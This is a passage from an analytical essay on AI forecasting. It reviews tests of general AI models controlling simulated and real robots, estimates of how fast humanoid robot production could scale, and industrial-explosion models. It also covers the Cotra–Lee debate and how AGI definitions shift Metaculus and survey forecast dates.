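The best evidence on Binder's claim comes from giving a robot to a general-purpose model not built for robotics. Berman and colleagues did this in kitchen simulations, with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks when they moved the arm directly. On a smaller set of tasks, adding a cursor that identified the object it pointed at and gave its distance raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in locating objects.

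In another test, the models supervised MolmoAct, a network trained to turn camera images and instructions into arm movements. They could accept, change or replace each movement it proposed. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than under any of the general models, because they overruled good suggestions. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, the strongest models sometimes succeeded. General intelligence seems to help a robot most in unfamiliar situations and to hurt its performance otherwise.

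Newer models have been tested on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot contest, with similar results.

In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 76%, and the general models beat specialised ones at following instructions and understanding space. All four general models lost to a specialised controller at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly because it lacked practical knowledge. When the testers told it in one sentence to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The models were also very slow, averaging 32.5 minutes per task in one set of tests.

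Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test from November. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a child-sized humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

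GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart beside a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

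These results look a lot like Moravec's paradox, since Astra's close predecessor scored nearly perfectly on extremely hard mathematics. They also partly support Binder. After a few practice runs, a model could control an unfamiliar body well enough to do several tasks perfectly, roughly as one would expect if general ability carries over to operating machines.

Because the test runs in a simulator, it leaves out real-world problems such as worn joints, slippery floors, and children who walk in front of the robot, and dropping a plate has no consequences. Ten tasks are also a small sample, and the average score depends heavily on how many of them involve cloth.

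Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index and finds that relative capabilities rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. General language models now rank first and second on the index, ahead of every system designed for robots. If the ninefold rise refers to the odds of beating a fixed opponent, it would raise a 50% chance of winning to 90%. The paper also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

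### What happens on real robots

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, humanoids running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The robots gathered sets of parts and sorted mixed metal brackets, according to Blanco (2026), writing for the hosting company Donweb.

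This was real work with real parts, but a success rate doesn't measure speed, and DeepMind has not published a protocol that would show how many attempts there were or how often people stepped in. Metal brackets are also rigid, and a car factory is one of the most orderly workplaces. The result therefore applies mainly to the factory share of Binder's manual work, and hardly at all to repairs. Because DeepMind trained the model specifically for robots, the result is also weaker evidence that general intelligence carries over to robots than the simulated test is.

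In a trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Germany, a wheeled humanoid robot moved containers for over eight hours, at 60 moves an hour, with a success rate above 90% (The Next Web, *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant*, 2026). At exactly 90%, it would have failed 48 times in eight hours, or once every ten minutes, which few employers would accept from a human worker.

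Small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If each step works 96% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it completes ten steps only 66% of the time and 20 steps only 44% of the time. Apple's HALO system shows the effect on a real G1. Trained in simulation, it succeeded in 91% of 360 attempts at single tasks in rooms it had not mapped, according to Yicai (2026). Its success rate fell to 70% on combined tasks, and to 50% when it had to duck past an obstacle, walk to a target and push a box. HALO relies on sight, and did worse at tasks with a lot of contact when the object was out of view. Apple's researchers suggest adding a sense of touch, which is consistent with Brooks's views.

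In 2025, Benjie Holson, a former Google roboticist, published a set of household challenges for humanoids that he thought were beyond existing systems. The company Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. He didn't shorten the estimate further because making a robot reliable takes much longer than demonstrating what it can do. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

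### From one robot to a fleet

A single robot would most likely be run by a general model that sets goals and detects mistakes, connected to a specialised controller that moves the joints. With this setup, an AGI could probably operate most vehicles and do most routine factory work after some practice. I would put less trust in a forecast that it could rewire an old building soon afterwards.

 

Reliability matters even more with many robots. Suppose each robot in a fleet fails six times an hour, as the Siemens robot would at 90% success, and each failure takes a person one minute to fix. One attendant could then look after at most ten robots, so a fleet of 10,000 would need 1,000 attendants on every shift. If each robot failed only once in 1,000 moves, ten attendants would be enough.

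An AGI could reduce the number of attendants robots need, without making the robots more dexterous, by recognising when something has gone wrong and telling the robot to try another way. It could also pass a job to a more suitable machine. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes robots of different types handing tasks to one another, for instance from a wheeled robot to a humanoid that copes better with rough ground. Robots of the same design could also share what they learn, as copies of other AIs can, but each robot would still have to be manufactured.

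## How long would it take to go from AGI to large robot fleets?

If an AGI that could operate robots appeared tomorrow, companies would probably need several years to build tens of millions of robots, and perhaps ten years or more to reach a billion. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once machines can build more machines without human labour. Others think machines will depend on people for decades.

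### Why software copies in minutes and robots don't

A trained model is a file, and a 10-gigabit network link can copy a one-terabyte file to another data centre in about 13 minutes. The new copy needs chips to run on, but it can use existing ones.

A leap in AI might make all existing robots more useful almost at once, because a company could send a better model to every robot it owns overnight. But the fleet could grow only as fast as factories built new robots, and each new robot takes about as much metal, wiring and assembly as the first. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid. Reducers are precise gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement.

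### How many humanoids are there?

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) put the worldwide total at just over 22,000, while the market researcher IDC put it at nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in that period (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

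The counts differ even for a single manufacturer. IDC credits AgiBot, the market leader, with over 8,600 robots in those six months, while Counterpoint credits it with 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The trackers presumably disagree about what counts as a humanoid or a shipment. This hardly matters for long-range forecasts, since a factor of two is only one doubling.

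All the counts show rapid growth. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made roughly 16,000 humanoids in all of 2025. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which brought its total for the year to more than 38,000.

Few of these robots replace workers. Manufacturing received 13% of the shipments Counterpoint counted in the first half of 2026 and logistics received 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Such robots can succeed commercially, for example by performing tea ceremonies for tourists, without being able to assemble other robots.

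### How fast could ordinary factories expand?

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume human engineers, managers and workers still run the factories, so robots don't yet speed up their own production.

The first delay is building the factories. A new one takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

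Of all the parts, reducers limit production most. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, the type that moves a robot's thighs, and each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six. If robot makers bought every one, they could build 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras and batteries are far less scarce. The design has fairly crude hands. Dexterous ones, such as Tesla's with about 50 actuators each, could triple or more than triple the number of reducers per robot, so a fleet for delicate work would probably grow more slowly than a fleet for moving boxes.

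Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, three years after the leap. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. By comparison, IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 a year by 2030.

War production offers some support for the higher numbers. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But a government at war can order car factories to make something else, while a company that wants more gears usually has to outbid other customers. On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work might attract more money than any wartime programme did.

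Recent growth in humanoid robot production is a poor guide to growth after AGI. Production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but it started from a tiny base and the robots were mostly for research and marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, doubled every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry, took about eight years to double.

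### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, covers what could happen once AI takes over from human managers and workers. It divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

They expect growth in physical production to start later than growth in AI ability, because thinking tasks are easier to automate. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy, people have left far more records of how to do it, and it happens entirely on computers.

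They also expect physical growth to be slower at first. They estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and that algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these mean a dollar buys at least 2.8 times as much AI each year. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, a gain of only 1.2 to 2 times each year. Each round of physical improvement also takes longer, since a complex factory can take years to build, while a developer can train a new model in months.

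**AI-directed human labour** needs no new robots. Workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI watches what they do, gives advice and coordinates large projects. A novice electrician might hear which wire to disconnect, while the same AI makes sure the next cable delivery arrives on time.

Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better organisation might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers by moving into manual work. Multiplying these gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10.

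Tenfold is probably too high. The best firms do better partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Twice as many builders would also need more cranes and concrete. With more cautious factors of 1.5, 2 and 1.3, output would rise less than fourfold. Even that would be enormous, and could come before robots are good at using their hands.

**Autonomous robot factories** come next, because there is a limit to how fast people can work. Together, these factories could reproduce themselves without human labour, so no single robot would need to build a copy of itself. For example, one factory might make motors, another the machines that wind the motors, and a third the steel for both.

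To estimate how quickly such factories could double in number, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so replacing all that capital would take about two years of production. They think skilful AI management could cut this to a year or less. One of their appendices gives a more cautious estimate, that early doublings would take "on the order of a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

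**Nanotechnology** is the most speculative stage. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area per gram and can absorb what they need more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought puts the limit for machines at days or weeks, and Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?* The animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could make a machine that reproduces that fast and also builds turbines.

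### Binder's model of a self-building economy

The ratio of manufacturing output to capital counts a dollar of biscuits the same as a dollar of machine tools, although only the tools help build more factories. Binder avoids this by using input-output analysis, working from the same industry tables as the estimate of manual work. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of America's steel requirements for 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

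Binder's calculation has four steps.

1. **Record what each industry uses.** US government tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that go into the metal. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment.
2. **Replace the workers.** Each industry gets computing power in place of all its workers, and robot bodies in place of those who do physical work.
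3. **Stop consumption.** Everything the economy makes goes into materials, repairs or new capacity, and nothing goes to households.
4. **Find the fastest growth rate.** The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the highest rate at which such an economy can keep expanding.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's analysis, sets this out as a balance between what the economy makes and what it uses. Without consumption or trade, it comes to

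$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Bx$$

Here $x$ lists each industry's yearly output. $Ax$ is what the industries use up in production, such as steel and electricity, and $Dx$ is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. $Bx$ is all the equipment and buildings they need to produce $x$, so growing at rate $g$ takes $g\,Bx$ of new equipment and buildings each year.

With one industry, the calculation is simple. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, and requires a dollar's worth of machines. That leaves 50 cents for new machines, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. With continuous growth, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / 0.5$, about 1.4 years. With 402 industries, a computer has to find the mix in which every industry gets what it needs and none makes things that nobody can use.

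The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row adds a complication to those above it.

| Assumptions | Machines used as they are today | Machines staffed around the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and chips cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
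| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, materials tied up for two years in a half-built factory could have more than quadrupled elsewhere. Even with these delays, output doubles in well under two years if all of it is reinvested.

The cost of robots affects the doubling time surprisingly little, because robots are a small share of what the economy has to build. In the fastest-growing mix, robots account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. If robots cost ten times as much and the AI needed ten times as much computing power, the doubling time at today's level of machine use would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1.

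Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because a new factory is useless without workers. Binder thinks the maximum growth rate is higher than the table suggests, since companies designed their 2017 production methods around human labour. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would slow growth, raising the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, not counting construction delays.

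These are maximum rates for a fully automated economy, so we can't use them to predict when or whether one will exist. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, reasonably objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

Even 402 industries are too few to give every critical part its own entry. A shortage of precision gears could hold up robot production while the machinery industry as a whole had plenty of capacity. Investors would have a strong incentive to fix the shortage, so it would probably delay production by a year or two rather than stop it permanently.

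### Starting from today's economy

The economy of 2026 produces mostly consumer goods and services, such as restaurant meals, and very few of the machines that make machines. Binder therefore also models how it could become the fast-growing kind if AGI arrived today. Investors would bid up the price of machine tools and hire more construction workers, so physical goods might become more expensive at first, and factories might employ more people.

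Electricity generation is one of the slowest parts to expand, because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive. Binder finds that it would double in about four years, then again in another two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. That growth is somewhat faster than Denain and Rivière expect, though only Binder's estimate includes robots building more robots.

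Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The arithmetic is right, but production could grow that much only if those people had the necessary skills and lived in the right places. A former accountant in Ohio could do little about a jammed conveyor in a Chilean copper mine, though an AI might be able to talk someone at the mine through the repair.

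### Does a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

Binder gives a simple reason why investors would rush to buy robots. Suppose a $30,000 humanoid does the work of someone who costs $30 an hour, and works every hour of the year:

$$\frac{\$30{,}000}{\$30 \times 8{,}760} \approx 0.114 \text{ years} \approx 6 \text{ weeks}$$

The sum leaves out energy, computing, repair and integration (fitting the robot into a workplace). Energy is a minor cost, since a robot drawing one kilowatt continuously would use about $900 of electricity a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Computing might also be cheap. Binder's central estimate is that one $425,000 server could replace more than a hundred workers, but that depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000.

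Repair and integration could matter far more. Suppose the robot works only half the time because of charging and breakdowns, and is half as fast as a person. It then does $65,700 worth of work a year. If repairs and other running costs take $15,700 of that, and integration costs as much as the robot, the payback time is $60,000 divided by $50,000 a year, or about 14 months. That is about ten times as long as six weeks, but most companies would still welcome it.

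A short payback time also doesn't mean that the number of robots can double equally fast. In Forethought's version of the calculation, a $100,000 robot earns $240,000 a year and pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because companies spread that cost over many years of production. To double the fleet in five months, companies would have to build new factories in weeks. This is one reason Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year. The $30 wage would also fall once robots competed with each other for work.

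### From a million to a billion

Ten doublings turn one million robots into about one billion (a factor of 1,024). How long this takes depends entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time from a million to a billion |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 6 years | 60 years |
| 1 year at first, then half as long after every three doublings | 5.4 years |

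The last row uses Forethought's estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled, because companies learn to make things more cheaply as they make more. Todd suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that costs fall by about 20% each time production doubles. Ten doublings would then reduce the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000.

A forecaster who starts from humanoid robots has to add a few years. Companies have made about 54,000 of them since the start of 2025, so the first million is more than four doublings away. Amazon already has a million simpler robots, but it took 13 years to reach that number.

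A billion robots that each drew one kilowatt around the clock would use about 8,800 terawatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates now. The last few doublings of the fleet would therefore depend on power stations at least as much as on robot factories.

### What would it take to do without people?

Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient AI population must be able to keep growing even if every human died, so a billion robots wouldn't qualify if they still depended on people for chips or spare parts.

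In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the production chain that robots would have to run. They would mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power plants for the chips. They would also have to repair all of this as it wore out, find substitutes when a raw material ran short, and perhaps protect the power grid from solar storms.

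At the start of 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Binder disagree less about growth rates than their dates suggest. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion practical robots. Starting from a thousand robots, that is 17 to 20 doublings, or one every 6 to 14 months, which is about as fast as in Binder's model. Lee's later date comes mostly from doubts about when such a prototype will exist and whether machines can ever take over the last few tasks.

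Repair is one of Lee's main concerns. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot might need a new elbow motor every week. At $2,000 per replacement, that would come to $104,000 a year, more than three times the price of a $30,000 robot. Lee points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate and still haven't. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects reliability, maintenance and thin profits. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a robot that could do any manual job would earn far more than a delivery robot and justify far more spending on repairs.

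**Permits** slow down anything that people have to build. Cotra guesses that deployment would lag ability by a couple of years at most. That guess already allows for permits, and it is short partly because the AI industry isn't heavily regulated. Binder says that if one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. Factories can relocate like this more easily than mines, which have to be where the ore is.

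Chip-making depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because they would lack what thousands of people in Taiwan know, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

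Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that the AI would be good enough at learning to work it out from textbooks and experiments. Lee questions how profitable that training would be, since replacing the workers might not make an existing factory run much faster. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outgrowing what TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply, so companies badly want new factories, but they lack skilled people to run them.

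The first reply is convincing for chip factories but weaker for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation might save only a few salaries. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this problem, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do those jobs without specific training for each one. The argument therefore depends again on whether AI can match human dexterity.

The last 1% of the work may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects companies to use cheap specialised machines for most of a job and a person for the rest, because that costs less than a humanoid that can do everything. Those people would be spread around the world, in mines and crawl spaces and up telephone poles. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, but can imagine a large AI civilisation that needs only thousands. Lee thinks it would need many more. Nobody has mapped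 the whole chain to find out, but Cotra would like somebody to.

Lee accepts that AI could direct a whole society of willing people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. This closely resembles Forethought's first stage, so even a sceptic about robots could expect AI to run most physical production fairly early.

Cotra's forecast also includes the possibility that superintelligent AI could skip robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which she considers hard to rule out. Anyone who thinks that route is very unlikely should probably give a later date than she does.

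Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint counted nearly four times as many shipments in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. That should shift his view a little, but he was thinking of cheap, reliable robots that do useful work, and fewer than one in five of the newly shipped robots went to factories or warehouses.

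## How far do forecast dates move when the definition changes?

Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast by a few months or several decades, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. The best evidence comes from groups of similar people who answered differently worded questions at about the same time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the wording moved the median by about three years in 2026. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, it moved the median by 69 years, far more than the difference between the two definitions justifies.

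### Two Metaculus questions

Metaculus lets anyone publish forecasts and combines them into a community median. Its two best-known questions about AGI are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which is about a fairly modest system, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), which is about a more capable one. Each question has four resolution criteria and counts as answered only when a single AI system meets all four.

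| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner silver prize, from an old chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Get 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on exam-style questions from many fields |
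| Mathematics or code | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Reach a set success rate on programming problems from the APPS benchmark |
| Game or robot | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Use a robot to assemble a 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari racing car |

The questions also use different humans as the comparison. According to the wording in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the tasks in the weak AI question should be easy for a typical college graduate, while those in the general AI question need only be possible for some humans.

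The robot criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because one successful demonstration is enough. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps, and a robot gets each step right 99% of the time but can't correct its mistakes. It would finish about 13% of its cars ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). That is too unreliable for factory use, but the first success would probably satisfy the criterion. The AI also needs only one robot, so even "general AI" requires very little infrastructure.

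The next table compares the medians on four occasions. The brackets give the dates by which forecasters see a 25% and a 75% chance.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap between medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 5 years 8 months |
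| About June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 4 years 8 months |
| Between late June and late October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3 years 2 months |

The first two rows come from Barnett's and Anthony's question pages, the third from Metaculus' list of questions as of about June, and the last from a Metaculus list that may predate GPT-6 Astra. About 1,800 people have answered the weak question and about 1,900 the general one, and many presumably answered both.

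The gap between the dates for the two definitions roughly halved in a year. Progress in robotics may be one reason, but small changes in the gap mean little, since it also moved by six months within a few weeks in October 2025. The dates can move just as much when the wording stays the same. Around February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030. By mid-October it had moved three and a half years later, slightly more than the latest gap between the two definitions, and it has since come most of the way back.

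### How much of the gap is the robot?

The robot requirement could explain all, some or none of the latest gap between the forecast dates. The exam questions and programming problems probably explain little of it. Longterm Wiki judged that 2025 models such as o3 were close to meeting the language and reasoning criteria but lagged well behind in coding and robotics. AI has become far better at coding since then, so the main remaining explanations are the robot requirement and the harder Turing test.

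The Turing test delays the resolution of both questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that even the easier version is the hardest of the four weak criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent. An AI that passed it would still have to pass as human for two hours, with images and sound, to meet the general question's criteria. If that took another year, the robot requirement would account for the remaining two years or so of the gap. This split is only a guess, and forecasts on a version of the general question without the robot would be a much better guide to the requirement's effect.

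A delay of two years doesn't mean that forecasters expect the robot to arrive late. Judging from the range in the table, they give weakly general AI roughly an 80% chance of arriving by November 2030. Suppose the harder Turing test adds nothing, and progress on robots is independent of the rest. A 62.5% chance that a robot can build the car by then is enough to bring the combined probability down to one half:

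$$0.8 \times 0.625 = 0.5$$

The median for the robot alone could therefore be earlier than the median for general AI. More generally, when a definition combines several uncertain conditions, each might be likely to be met by 2030, but the chance that all of them will be is lower, so the median for the whole definition is later.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

The written criteria are a poor match for what most people mean by AGI. All the tasks are short, so an AI could pass them and still fail at a month-long project. An AI could also do nearly all office work without passing. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Passing would also require somebody to build an AI that pretends to be a person and then organise the test. The weak question also requires that the training data contain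 fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to verify because developers rarely publish what they train on.

There is some evidence that forecasters take these details into account. Around December 2024, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was December 2026. By June 2026 it had slipped to June 2028, even though AI had improved very quickly. People forecasting a general idea of AGI would probably have moved their dates earlier, so the later median may reflect forecasters who had read the criteria and saw that nobody was hurrying to run the test.

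A third Metaculus question, on the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligence, suggests the opposite. Its latest median is 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Taken literally, these medians imply that forecasters expect a superintelligence before an AI that can pass for human for two hours and build a model car. The gap was wider in October 2025, at almost three years, with superintelligence in about July 2030 and general AI in June 2033.

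These dates don't strictly contradict each other, because medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. A superintelligence defined by thinking alone might also be bad at handling small car parts. But it seems more likely that many people answer each headline separately, using their own idea of "AGI" or "superintelligence". The Metaculus dates therefore probably mix forecasts about the written criteria with forecasts about the general idea, in unknown proportions.

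### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes two of the survey's questions about machines outperforming people at everything, each put to a different random group.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
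| --- | --- | --- |
| What machines must be able to do better and more cheaply than people | Every task | Every occupation |
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

The definitions are nearly identical. Both include physical work and a cost limit, and both are about what machines could do, not what employers would use them for.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do everything a surgeon does, from reading scans to closing wounds, can do a surgeon's job. At worst, combining the separate skills would take a few more years. Full automation of occupations could even come before machines can do every task, because "every task" might include things that nobody does for a living. The definitions therefore justify a gap of a few years at most. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the forecasts were over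 60 years apart in each of AI Impacts' surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, with a gap of 104 years in 2022.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who answered about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind.
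- Some people may have thought that automating occupations involves physical work but automating tasks doesn't.
- Some may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had actually adopted the machines.

The last explanation is especially plausible, because the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues, which is devoted to AGI forecasts, makes the same mistake. It describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly rules out. A researcher filling in a long survey could misread the question in the same way.

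Physical work is a less convincing explanation. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, with 91 answers, followed by jobs in the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which involves a lot of manual work, came third with 56. Respondents also gave AI an even chance of being able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, or by about 2040. They seem to have thought work like their own would be harder to automate than an electrician's.

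The survey's dates are inconsistent in another way. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after they expected machines to be better than people at every task. The gap is well within the uncertainty, but it is another sign that people don't base their date for "every task" on their dates for individual tasks.

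### Same definition, twice the wait

The wording of the question can change forecast dates even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely it was to be feasible within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get their headline date of 2047.

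The statistical analysis adds more uncertainty. Researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. These judgements matter most for very late dates such as 2116, which depends heavily on the shape of the curves because it is more than 40 years beyond the last year that the fixed-year questions usually mentioned. The 69-year gap shows how much the answers depend on the survey questions, but it is very weak evidence of when the last job will be automated.

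### Newer surveys

The 2023 survey is now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran another at the end of 2024, and the headline of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". That survey is now two years old, and one of its forecasts has already proved badly wrong, as the next part explains.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left dates out of *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers conducted in the summer of 2024. They criticise the 2023 survey for treating its respondents as experts with special knowledge of the future, and think that such forecasts hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. The 69-year gap supports the first criticism, because people who knew the answer would not change it by decades when somebody replaced "tasks" with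 "occupations". The second is less fair to Grace and colleagues, who published the wide spread of individual forecasts. Without dates, nobody can later check whether the researchers were right.

O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a smaller survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This view is compatible with almost any date, because researchers could find other approaches next year or never.

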